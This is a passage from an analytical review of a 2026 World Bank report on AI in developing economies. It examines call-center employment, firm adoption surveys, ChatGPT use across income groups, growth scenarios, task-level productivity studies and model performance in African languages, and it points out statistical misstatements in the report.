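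The sources also count different things. Revelio Labs builds its global estimates largely from online professional profiles, which may miss many call center workers. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) attributes the Philippine total to the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, which has reason to sound confident because it represents the industry. That total is for 2025, so it doesn't rule out a downturn in 2026.

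Even the Philippine figures are weaker than the industry once hoped. It had planned to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, which would require growth of 9.6 percent a year from the 2025 level. The best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4 percent a year. The Straits Times notes that this is close to 2025's 3.7 percent growth, so the lower target may correct an unrealistic one. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring. But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if AI let each worker handle more business.

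People who leave call centers seldom move into better jobs. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs in middle-income countries went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### New jobs in AI

AI has also created jobs, but mostly in high-income countries and for people with advanced skills. In the first half of 2025, employers in high-income countries asked for AI skills in only about 1 percent of jobs, and the share in middle-income countries was less than a fifth of that. India, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia led the middle-income group. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40 percent of the AI jobs in developing countries in 2024, so a call center agent would need considerable retraining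 to get one.

China seems to be moving much faster. About 26.2 percent of openings at its "new economy" companies in early 2026 were AI-related, up from 2.3 percent a year earlier, according to figures from the job platform Maimai in another article by Caixin Global (2026). It is hard to believe that the work itself changed that much in a year. Some employers have probably added AI to the descriptions of existing jobs.

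Developing countries other than China have a larger share of the less skilled jobs in the AI supply chain, such as data entry and data labeling. Data labelers mark objects in images or flag abusive text so that AI models can learn from the examples. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labeled text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in late 2021 and early 2022. For someone working 40 hours a week all year, that is about $2,700 to $4,200 a year. Such pay may compare well with informal work in Nairobi, but it is a tiny part of what AI companies spend, and labelers have little bargaining power when a client can move the work to another country. These jobs may not last, because AI can also do some of the labeling.

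On average, the companies the World Bank surveyed expect AI to increase their workforce by 6 to 7 percent within three years. Some of these forecasts must be wrong if the companies are counting on taking customers from one another. The Bank also asked each company only about its own employees, so an American company's answer would leave out any workers its contractor employs in Manila.

### Taxes and social insurance

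The World Bank advises governments to use social insurance to protect people who lose their jobs and to correct taxes that favor machines over workers. These taxes can eliminate jobs that make economic sense. Suppose a worker earns $400 a month and software that does the same work costs $440. The worker is cheaper, but if the employer also has to pay 15 percent of wages in social contributions, the worker costs $460 and the employer buys the software.

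Lowering taxes on labor is a sensible response, but those taxes often pay for pensions and health care, so a government that cuts them has to find the money elsewhere. Taxing AI instead would discourage the adoption that the Bank wants to speed up. It would also be hard to enforce, since a firm can buy AI as an online subscription from abroad and the tax office would have to decide which software counts as AI.

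Neither change would directly affect most workers in poor countries, because informal workers and their employers generally pay no payroll taxes. In outsourcing, a country such as the Philippines can make its agents cheaper by cutting contributions, but it can't tax a chatbot that an American bank runs in the United States.

Social insurance has a similar gap. Unemployment insurance usually pays people who lose a formal job after contributing for some time, such as experienced call center agents. But much of the damage so far has come through weaker hiring, and graduates who never get a first job have made no contributions. Freelancers often haven't either. Governments could support both groups with benefits funded by general taxes, at a higher cost to the budget.

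Training is the other obvious remedy, and Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that governments should judge it by whether trainees find work, keep it and earn more. He also wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships, because AI is taking over the simple tasks that recruits used to learn from. Firms may be reluctant to pay for apprenticeships, since a competitor can hire the apprentice as soon as the training ends, so governments would probably have to cover some of the cost.

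## How businesses in developing countries use AI

About 20 percent of formal businesses in six developing countries have recently used an AI chatbot in their work, compared with 34 percent in the United States. The relative gap is wider for more advanced tools. In the developing countries, 10 percent of firms use AI agents or automate part of their workflow with AI, compared with 24 percent of American firms. These figures come from the Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption, which the World Bank carried out for the 2026 report.

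### Which firms the Bank asked

The Bank interviewed 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, 358 in Jordan and 392 in the United States. All had already answered its standard Enterprise Survey, a longer questionnaire on subjects such as finance and corruption. In India, the Bank conducted the interviews by telephone in March and April 2026, completing them with 1,355 of the 10,479 firms in its pool (World Bank 2026). It adjusted the weights so that these firms would still represent the original population. Such adjustments can correct for known differences, such as size, but not for the chance that owners who like AI are more willing to talk about it.

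All the firms are registered and have at least five employees, so the survey misses most workers in poorer countries. Even the "small" firms, with 5 to 19 workers, are larger than most businesses in those countries. The Indian survey covers manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, information technology and professional services. It leaves out farms, banks, schools and clinics, and also call centers, where AI seems to be affecting jobs most.

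The 20 percent figure is a simple average of six countries, so Jordan counts as much as India. The World Bank notes in an endnote that firms in Kenya and Nigeria report rates similar to those in the United States, while firms in the other four countries report lower rates. If Kenya and Nigeria are both at about 34 percent, the other four must average about 13 percent. An average that weighted India by its size would probably be well below 20 percent.

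The average may also change as the Bank adds countries. It ran the survey in Malaysia and Türkiye too, but was still processing the answers when it wrote the report. Nayyar and colleagues list both countries' files among the survey data.

### Small firms and larger ones

| Firms using AI | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |
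| Agents or automation, 5–19 workers | 8% | 14% |
| Agents or automation, 20 or more workers | 14% | 42% |

Small firms in the developing countries are fairly close to small American firms in their use of AI, but larger firms are far behind their American counterparts. These larger firms are no more likely to use agents or AI automation than American firms with 5 to 19 workers.

Among small firms in the six countries, 17 percent use chatbots, compared with 24 percent in the United States. Gill's foreword, which mentions only the encouraging findings, says that one in five small firms uses them, "only modestly below" the American share. But one in five is the figure for firms of all sizes, and the American equivalent is 34 percent. The gap between small firms is uncertain because the American sample is small. If about half of its 392 firms have fewer than 20 workers, sampling error alone is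 roughly 6 percentage points either way.

The gap in AI use between small firms in developing countries and those in the United States is narrow, partly because small American firms don't use AI much either and partly because chatbots are unusually easy to start using. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use some form of AI, mostly chatbots on mobile phones. Firms typically use AI to summarize information, draft and translate text, and deal with customers.

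Some small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria were using generative AI less than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 people at 21 of these businesses, conducted between July and October 2023. Thirteen of the businesses were in professional services or creative work, and most interviewees dealt with clients. The researchers chose people who already used generative AI at work, so the interviews can't show how common such use was.

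### How deeply firms use AI

A firm that occasionally translates an email with ChatGPT counts as a user, just like one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. To capture the difference, the Bank built an index of AI sophistication from four things:

- whether the firm uses any AI;
- whether it uses agents, process automation or AI-driven robots;
- whether it uses AI for advanced tasks, such as coding, or in several parts of the business;
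- whether it has a customized tool.

Larger American firms score 100 on this index, 48 points more than larger firms in the developing countries. The gap between small American firms and small firms in the developing countries is 13 points. A firm without AI can't score on any of the index's four parts, so the index partly measures adoption again.

The gaps in older technology are much smaller, at 6 points for larger firms and 3 for small ones. Most of the firms in developing countries already use messaging apps, have a website or social media page, and run standard software such as Excel. The Bank infers that they could quickly adopt a good AI tool if someone built one. That may be optimistic, because only about three in ten of the firms' workers use a computer every day.

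#### What predicts adoption

Firms are more likely to use AI if they export, spend on research, have recently introduced a product or follow structured management practices, such as setting and monitoring targets. The Bank describes a firm above the median for management as "17 percent more likely" to adopt AI than one below it, but the underlying estimate is 17 percentage points, a much larger gap. If 12 percent of the worse-managed firms used AI, a gap of 17 percentage points would mean that 29 percent of the better-managed firms did, while 17 percent more would mean only 14 percent.

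The Bank makes the opposite mistake with labor productivity, writing that a 1 percent increase in productivity goes with a 1.2 percent increase in the likelihood of adoption. Its model uses the logarithm of productivity, so the coefficient of 1.2 means that adoption is 1.2 percentage points more likely when productivity is about 2.7 times as high. Doubling productivity therefore goes with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points (1.2 × ln 2), which is a very weak relationship.

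These are all correlations. Good managers may be quicker to see uses for AI, but well-managed firms also tend to be larger, and the Bank's estimates control for country and sector but apparently not for size. Teaching management to small firms would therefore not necessarily raise adoption by 17 points.

### Why other surveys give different rates

Surveys of business AI use produce such different rates that comparing one survey with another is risky. An earlier World Bank report put "intentional" adoption at only 8 percent of firms even in advanced economies. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says 69 percent of businesses in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported using AI. That survey asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The American rate of 34 percent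 in the Bank's Enterprise Survey covers only chatbots and includes many small firms. Comparing countries within the Bank's survey is therefore more useful than relying on any single percentage.

The choice of firms to survey matters just as much. In June 2025, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, surveyed more than 2,200 firms in over 85 countries. About 40 percent used AI in their operations or products, according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. That is higher than in the Enterprise Survey, but these firms were all backed by IFC or by investment funds in its portfolio. The result shows what well-financed companies in developing countries can do, but it is a poor guide to AI use in a typical shop or workshop.

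### ChatGPT use by income group

Figures for individuals show a much wider gap than those for businesses. The World Bank estimates the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

| Country income group | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although exposure to AI was only three times as high. The gap is even larger across the whole population, because only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet. On these figures, roughly 0.2 percent of people in low-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 23 percent in high-income countries.

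The estimates use web traffic data to count the internet addresses that visit ChatGPT. Someone who uses it on a phone, a laptop and an office computer may be counted three times, which the Bank says inflates the figures for rich countries in particular. In poorer countries, mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, which can lead to an undercount. The method also misses other chatbots, including those inside messaging apps. The true gap is therefore probably narrower than 36 to 1, but still large.

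Few people in China use ChatGPT, so for a different chart the Bank replaced the country's ChatGPT figure with 53 percent, based on estimates of the use of other AI platforms. If that estimate is even roughly right, the 5.8 percent figure is a poor guide to AI use in upper-middle-income countries, which include China.

Newer figures for some large developing countries are far higher. The Nation's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* ranks India first and reports AI usage rates of 76 percent in Brazil and 72 percent in South Africa, compared with 64 percent in the United States. AI use has certainly grown since April 2025, but these figures can't be shares of all workers in India or Brazil, where many people do farm or manual work and have little reason to use AI. Polls like this tend to reach educated people with good internet access. The figures may show that office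 workers in Mumbai use AI as much as those in Chicago, which would be consistent with low use among Indian firms as a whole.

### Does AI advice help small businesses?

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. A randomly chosen group had access to a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and the study compared their revenues and profits with those of the other entrepreneurs.

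In a trial of 640 businesses, Otis and colleagues found no detectable effect of generative AI on average business performance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well at the start may have gained more than 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly ended up nearly 10 percent worse off. An earlier version put the loss at about 8 percent. If the two groups were equal in size, a gain of 15 percent and a loss of 10 percent would average out to a gain of 2.5 percent, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

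The World Bank describes the trial inconsistently. In one passage it says the chatbot improved performance, but not for less profitable businesses, omitting that it seems to have harmed them. Elsewhere it acknowledges the harm and explains that strong entrepreneurs used the chatbot to get more tailored advice, while weak ones followed generic suggestions. The published paper supports only part of this explanation. It finds that the two groups acted on different suggestions, but no sign that they asked different questions or got different advice.

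The entrepreneurs who most needed business expertise did worse with an AI adviser, apparently because choosing among its suggestions took some of the expertise they lacked. This complicates the report's central argument that AI helps most where expertise is scarcest. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might offer fewer bad ideas or collect more information about the business before answering. But advice that would suit one shop can still ruin a neighboring shop that has little cash.

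#### Training firms to use AI

Two studies suggest that training can help, though neither focused on poor countries. In Czechia, a high-income country, a program called AI Klub gave small and medium-sized firms training, contact with one another and a chance to try different tools. The World Bank reports that the program raised AI adoption by 26 percent, and that participants' sales and profits grew more than those of similar firms that did not complete it.

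That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because firms that finish a course may be better run than those that drop out. The researchers designed the study as a randomized trial, which avoids this problem if they compare everyone offered a place with everyone who was not. The results may be preliminary, because the Bank cites a 2025 paper for them and the trial's registration, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (2025), gives an end date of February 2026.

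The other study followed start-ups from middle- and high-income countries through a three-month program. Some attended workshops on how companies built around AI organize their work. They found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, completed 12 percent more tasks and had about 1.9 times as much revenue. That is a large revenue difference for a few workshops, but start-up revenue often begins close to zero and a few successes can pull up an average, so the figure is a poor guide to what established businesses would gain.

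AI may also help people start businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of more than 12.8 million new Chinese firms, found that business formation rose after ChatGPT's release in places with stronger AI skills. Small firms and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase, and new firms in these places had fewer shareholders and smaller management teams. The researchers think AI took over work that founders once needed partners to do. However, these places may have been growing faster for other reasons, and a rise in registrations does not show that the new firms will survive.

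### What firms say is stopping them

In the Enterprise Survey, the Bank asked firms that don't use AI for their main reason, and firms that do use it for the main obstacle to using it more. Firms most often said that they lacked knowledge of AI or found it too expensive. Privacy, skills, regulation, lack of data and disappointing earlier experience were less common answers. Each firm could choose only one answer, so the results understate problems that usually come second.

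The seven obstacles in the Bank's chart do not include electricity or internet access, which the report treats as the foundations for AI. This may be because registered firms that answer telephone surveys usually have both, and businesses with neither are mostly outside the sample.

Firms also complain about cost, even though anyone with a phone can use a basic chatbot for free. The World Bank notes that firms in some countries have trouble paying for more than this, because they struggle to get foreign currency or to use a credit card with a foreign AI supplier. Custom tools also require money up front, which more than a third of firms in most countries name as a key barrier, according to the Milken Institute, an American think tank. The institute also found that firms use AI more in countries where finance is easier to get.

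Businesses can lack knowledge about AI in several ways, from never having heard of a useful product to not knowing when to trust one. Jorge, who runs a six-person software firm in San Salvador, told the Bank that AI lets his company take on unfamiliar technical work and answer clients faster. His main difficulty is finding people who understand what AI can and can't do for a given task. A directory of AI suppliers, one of the Bank's suggestions, would help a farm cooperative that doesn't know AI soil analysis exists, but it wouldn't help Jorge find people with that understanding.

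AI may reach some businesses through their lenders before they use it themselves. In Kenya, the mobile money service M-PESA has used AI to score borrowers from their transactions and phone credit, to target 18 million people who previously had no bank account. Such scoring could help informal traders whom the Enterprise Survey leaves out. It could also shut some of them out of credit, since scoring models discriminated against women in simulations with data from a lender in emerging markets.

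## Growth forecasts and the claim of a century's progress in a decade

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year during the 2020s. Potential growth is the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. In advanced economies, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent.

In the optimistic scenario, AI would add 2.4 percentage points to growth in advanced economies, three times as much as in developing ones, so poorer countries would catch up more slowly. Without AI, output in developing economies grows 2.9 points faster than in advanced ones, and at those rates it doubles relative to theirs in about 25 years. With AI, the lead would shrink to 1.3 points and the doubling would take about 56 years. People in developing countries would still be better off than without AI, because their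 own economies would grow faster too.

The Bank's growth economists also count Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as developing economies, although both are high-income. The figures therefore include some high-income countries as well as low- and middle-income ones.

### Testing the slogan

In the optimistic scenario, economies grow by 4.9 percent a year with AI instead of 4.1 percent. After ten years, they are about 8 percent larger than they would otherwise have been, having achieved about twelve years of growth in ten. A century of growth at 4.1 percent would make an economy about 56 times as large, and achieving that in a decade would require growth of 49 percent a year.

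The slogan therefore makes sense only as a claim about access to expertise. The Bank gives no calculation for it in the overview, the foreword or the chapter on growth.

The figures for doctors allow a rough check. If the number of doctors per head in Sub-Saharan Africa grew by 1.8 percent a year, it would take a century to rise from 2.9 per 10,000 people to the world average of 16.7. At 3.5 percent, it would take about 50 years. To get there in a decade, AI would have to add the equivalent of 19 percent more doctors per head every year. A century is a reasonable guess for a country that trains doctors slowly, but whether AI could reduce that to a decade depends on how much of a doctor's work it can do.

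### The best and worst cases

In the least optimistic scenario, AI raises growth in advanced economies from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. The main text gives no matching figure for developing economies. If they again gained a third as much, their growth would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, and after ten years their output would be 0.3 percent higher than without AI.

Gill writes in the foreword that even the worst-case estimates would lift developing economies' potential growth above its "dismal average" in the first half of the 2020s. The estimates are almost bound to show this, because every scenario adds a positive number to the same baseline and none includes harms such as a financial crash or the loss of outsourcing contracts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that a sharp fall in expected AI profits could cut growth by about 0.4 points, according to MIT Sloan Management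 Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*.

The Bank credits its chart of these scenarios to Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm, two of its economists. But their study, the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), contains neither the 3.6 nor the 4.9 percent figure. Its three scenarios add 0.6, 1 and about 1.9 percentage points a year to global productivity growth between 2026 and 2039. Kose and Stamm assume equal gains in rich and poor countries and describe the results as an upper bound.

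The third scenario assumes a repeat of the strongest ten-year surge in productivity on record, but its gain is still smaller than the 2.4 points given for advanced economies in the 2026 report. Electricity added about 0.9 points a year in Europe once it was widely used, and computers and the internet added about 0.5 in the United States. Developing economies would grow by about 4.4 percent if AI instead added 1 point in advanced economies, near the top of the range that Kose and Stamm report for the United States, and again a third as much in developing economies.

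The dates are also odd, because more than half of the 2020s had passed by August 2026. If AI's effect began in 2026, advanced economies would have to grow by 7.2 percent a year through 2029 to average 3.6 percent over the decade, and developing ones by 6.1 percent to average 4.9. The Bank probably just added a yearly gain from AI to the decade's average. Growth of 3.6 and 4.9 percent is more plausible for some later period, when AI is benefiting these economies, than for the 2020s.

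Even so, the World Bank said at the launch that AI could "significantly boost" growth in developing economies before the end of the decade. Gill had been gloomier two months earlier, writing in June that "it is possible that this decade might already be lost," according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, and he placed his hopes in the 2030s. Axios also reports that the Bank forecast 3.6 percent growth in developing economies for 2026, below the 4.1 percent expected without AI.

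For the world, the median estimate is more useful than either extreme. Albert, Selcuk and colleagues (2026), in *Global Monthly*, put it at 0.6 percentage points a year over ten years, based on studies of the United States. Global potential growth is heading for 2.2 percent this decade, so an extra 0.6 points everywhere would return it to the 2.8 percent of the 2010s. That is still far below the 3.6 percent of the 2000s, as the Bank's Kenworthy and Papagianni point out. Developing economies have more lost growth to recover. Their potential growth averaged 5.9 percent in the 2000s, and even the 4.9 percent scenario would restore less than half of what they have lost since.

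### From tasks to national productivity

Most of these estimates use a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost cut in one part of an economy raises total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by the percentage saved multiplied by that part's share of output. If restaurants produce 5 percent of output and cut their costs by 10 percent, productivity rises by 0.5 percent.

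For AI, the calculation is roughly:

productivity gain ≈ share of output from exposed tasks × share of those tasks for which firms use AI × cost saving

Acemoglu estimated a total gain for the United States of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Other economists get much higher figures from similar arithmetic, without extreme assumptions, because the inputs multiply. The World Bank reports that estimates of the share of American tasks that AI will make more productive range from 5 to 15 percent. If an economist assumes three times as many tasks as Acemoglu and three times the saving on each, the gain is nine times as large, or about 0.6 points a year, which is the median estimate.

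Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also reach higher figures than Acemoglu by using more optimistic inputs, as do Francesco Filippucci and colleagues. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek go further and expect AI to speed up scientific discovery and innovation, which could keep growth higher for longer. Cheaper tasks alone raise output once, after which growth returns to its old rate.

An effect economists call Baumol's growth disease works against rapid growth. As AI makes some services cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things it can't speed up, such as haircuts or nursing care. Those slow-growing sectors then hold down average growth.

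#### A rich and a poor economy

The inputs below are invented, to show how the Bank compares countries.

| | Rich economy | Poor economy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from exposed tasks | 30% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks for which firms use AI | 40% | 20% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 25% | 25% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 3% | 1% |

The rich economy gains 2 percentage points more than the poor one. If firms in the poor economy used AI as much as those in the rich one, its gain would rise from 1 to 2 percent, closing half the gap. If its exposure rose to the rich economy's level first, its gain would be 1.5 percent, and higher adoption would then close the remaining three-quarters of the gap. Averaging the two orders, adoption accounts for about 63 percent of the difference and exposure for the rest.

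The Bank did this kind of calculation for 52 countries and found that advanced economies would gain more than twice as much productivity as developing ones. It attributed two-thirds of the difference to adoption and one-third to exposure. This supports its advice to governments, since they can do more in a few years to encourage AI use than to change what most people do for a living.

But adoption and exposure explain the whole difference only because the Bank applies the same cost saving everywhere. In practice, low wages shrink the saving. Suppose a $20 subscription saves a worker five hours a month. If the worker earns $20 an hour, the employer gains $80, but at $3 an hour the time is worth $15 and the employer loses $5. Free chatbots avoid this problem, but tools that automate whole processes usually cost money.

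The projections also hold adoption at its current level, but elsewhere in the same chapter the Bank expects AI use in developing countries to grow more than tenfold by 2035. This makes the optimistic scenario less optimistic for these countries than its name suggests. Gains can't grow tenfold, since firms can't use AI for more than all of their exposed tasks, and a person who tries a chatbot doesn't necessarily produce more. But if AI use spreads that fast, gains could exceed 4.9 percent.

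Higher AI use in developing countries wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap with rich ones. In the Bank's main adoption scenario, the gap in the share of people using AI widens from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035 because use grows more in rich countries.

### Gains on single tasks

The Bank's case for large savings comes from studies of particular tasks, nearly all of them office work. These are some of the results it lists:

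| Task | What researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Output | 15% higher |
| Simple writing | Time per task | 40% less |
| Programming | Time per task | 56% less |
| Email at 66 large firms | Time spent on email | 12% less |
| Forecasting | Accuracy | 24–28% better |
| Creative writing | Novelty and usefulness | 6–7% higher |

These percentages aren't comparable. A programmer who needs 56 percent less time per task can complete 127 percent more tasks an hour, so the gap between the programming and customer support results is far larger than it looks. The email result is less significant than it appears because it applies only to time spent on email. If email takes up a fifth of the week, spending 12 percent less time on it saves 2.4 percent of the worker's time.

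The Bank summarizes the range as 6 to 88 percent and describes the studies as measuring causal effects. The 88 percent figure does not belong there because it comes from a survey in which GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, asked developers how productive they felt. It may even be the share of developers who felt more productive, rather than the size of the gain.

Few of these studies took place in developing countries. The customer support study is an exception, since some of its agents worked in the Philippines. Less experienced workers often benefit most from AI, which is encouraging for countries short of skilled people. Experts sometimes gain little or even get slower.

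### Gains in whole firms

Firms' gains are respectable but much smaller than these experiments might suggest, because a typical job includes many tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied 12,000 European firms and found that adopting AI raised labor productivity, or output per unit of labor, by 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2024. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 750 American finance chiefs and found an implied gain, measured by revenue, of 0.8 percentage points in 2025 in finance and high-skill services, the industries where AI should help most.

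Evidence for the whole American economy is weaker. The World Bank writes that labor productivity in 2026 was 2.2 percent higher than forecasters expected in January 2020 "due to AI". Its source is an opinion column that Brynjolfsson published in the Financial Times in February. The January 2020 forecasts also predate the pandemic, the spread of remote work and other changes since. The comparison is consistent with a gain from AI, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of those changes.

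Researchers have found that AI raises the productivity of firms in China, especially large firms and those that were already productive. Shuang Luo and colleagues compared provinces and found a significant effect only where markets, finance and digital infrastructure were well developed. They measured AI by patents and investment, so their results apply more to places that develop the technology than to shops that use a chatbot. The pattern still fits the Bank's concern that AI will help the strongest firms first, as it did in the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser.

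Business owners in developing countries are more hopeful than the economists. In a survey, the Bank asked firms how much more they expected AI to help them produce in three years with the same workforce.

| Speed of AI progress | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Less rapid | 2% | 3% |
| Most likely | 11% | 7% |
| More rapid | 21% | 8% |

Firms in the developing countries expect larger gains than American firms do in the most likely case, the reverse of what the growth projections imply. The developing-country firms may have more easy improvements left to make. But they also use AI less, so they have less experience to base a forecast on, which the wide range of their answers seems to reflect.

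### Growth from building AI

In 2026, AI's clearest effect on growth has come from companies' spending to build it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes AI's effects on investment and trade as large and already observable, but its effects on productivity as uncertain in size and timing. American business investment excluding housing grew at an annual rate of almost 11 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while consumption grew by only 0.5 percent. Albert and colleagues attribute the investment growth to AI.

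The IMF expects a similar sequence. It estimates that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to global growth in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year over the medium term, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. The upper figure depends on countries adopting AI quickly and preparing for it well.

Some developing countries already earn money from this boom. Chips, electronics and other goods used for AI rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent at the end of 2025. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand are the largest exporters among developing countries. The Bank gives inconsistent figures for developing countries' share of these exports. It puts the share at about half in the overview but at about a third in chapter 4, or 39 percent with a narrower definition of the goods.

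Acemoglu's formula counts only savings from using AI, so it excludes all of this income. A country such as Malaysia could therefore gain more from AI than its adoption rate suggests. Malawi would benefit little because it has no comparable electronics industry. Malaysian exporters would also be among the first to suffer if American companies stopped building data centers.

AI could also increase trade by making it cheaper to translate documents, clear customs and find customers. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could raise global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040. The Bank notes that cross-border digital services have grown rapidly, but that no one has yet shown that AI caused the growth.

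### Fast arrival and slow payoff

The Bank argues that countries should hurry because major technologies now reach poorer countries sooner. The lag was about 80 years for steam and 20 for computers and the internet, and it seemed to be only months for ChatGPT. The United States accounted for more than 70 percent of ChatGPT's traffic at launch, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

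The comparison exaggerates the speed-up. The older lags measure how long poorer countries took to adopt a technology widely, whereas the ChatGPT figure shows only that people in middle-income countries had started visiting a website. The ChatGPT figure also leaves out low-income countries, which account for less than 1 percent of global ChatGPT use, according to Kose and Stamm.

The early arrival of a technology also does not guarantee early gains. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central shaft, and many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. Companies that bought computers also needed years to change their procedures and management. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails but otherwise works as before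 is at a similar early stage. In the Bank's survey, only a tenth of firms in developing countries used AI agents or automation.

Speeding up one step can also just move the bottleneck to another. A drug company that uses AI to find promising compounds faster still has to test them on patients, and it may not have the capacity to run more trials.

AI may raise productivity sooner than electricity did. Firms can try it on equipment they already own. Computers and the internet also took less time than electricity to raise productivity, although they raised it by less. New firms can organize around AI from the start and avoid rebuilding. This could favor developing countries with many young businesses, if those businesses can find customers and finance.

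Based on its simulation of Poland, the Bank also warns that a country that delays loses gains it can't recover later. A country that waits does lose the output it misses in the meantime, but it also gets cheaper and better tools and can copy what worked elsewhere. Waiting therefore does the most harm where firms can already use AI well. An early start would bring much smaller gains where firms lack reliable power or anyone who can judge a chatbot's advice.

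## Small AI and adaptation to local conditions

An AI tool can also disappoint because its developers built it for different conditions. The World Bank compares this to shipping a tractor made for thousand-acre cornfields to a farmer who grows cassava and millet on less than an acre. The farmer can see at once that the tractor is unsuitable, but people using an unsuitable AI model may not notice because it still gives answers that sound confident.

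The Bank lists four common mismatches: language, dialect, population and cultural assumptions. It proposes adapting existing models and, where power and internet are scarce, using what it calls small AI. The mismatches are real, but the best general models have improved a great deal since the tests the Bank cites, so the case for local models is now narrower than the report suggests.

### Language and dialect

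Models learn mostly from text, and a few languages dominate it. English accounts for 43 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, while people in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages. The number of people who speak a language matters less than the amount of digital text in it. Finnish has ample digital text, but Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, does not.

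The Bank writes that models are on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. This misstates its source. For *IrokoBench* (2024), Adelani, Ojo and colleagues hired professional translators to put questions on logic, school mathematics and general knowledge into African languages, then tested 16 large language models on them. The average score was 33.9 percent in the African languages, 62.8 percent in English and 56.3 percent in French, so the gaps are 29 and 22 percentage points. The 45 is a relative figure, meaning that models lose a little under half their score in the African languages.

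Those models date from 2024 or earlier. A more recent test, *AfrIFact* (2026), had models check claims about culture and news against evidence in ten African languages.

| Test | Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | GPT-4o (large) | 59% | 87% |
| IrokoBench | Gemma 2 27B (smaller, open-weight) | 37% | 76% |
| AfrIFact | GPT-5.2 (large) | 82–83% | 98–99% |
| AfrIFact | Gemma 3 12B (smaller, open-weight) | 52–57% | 83–86% |

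The tasks differ, so the rows don't measure progress exactly. GPT-5.2 also did worse in Swahili than in Twi, although Swahili has far more text online, which suggests some languages got harder questions.

The newest models do better. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each model's score on a multiple-choice test as a share of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2 percent in Swahili and 98.5 percent in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0 percent in Yoruba. The Yoruba results Anthropic listed in October 2025, on a different translated test, ranged from 46.1 to 78.9 percent. These are a developer's figures for its own products, and choosing among four answers is easier than writing a good one. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that older models had particular trouble translating into African languages,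 which requires writing as well as reading.

The Bank also says that ChatGPT recognizes only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa. That figure can't be true of current models, since GPT-5.2 correctly judged about 86 percent of the Hausa claims in AfrIFact. The Bank acknowledges in an endnote to the same chapter that recent models are increasingly good at the 13 official languages of Mali.

Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, gave eight models a small test of 50 questions and found that they performed 14 to 17 percentage points worse in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. Their answers were still fluent, so a reader who judged them by their grammar would have trusted too many of them.

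Dialect is a separate problem because most written Arabic is in the formal standard language, which nobody speaks at home. The Bank cites a 2026 study by Basemah Alshemali in which replacing one key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent. The study's title calls the swaps "adversarial", a term for inputs that researchers design to make a model fail. The result therefore shows how easily a model can fail, but probably overstates how often an ordinary Egyptian user would get a wrong answer.

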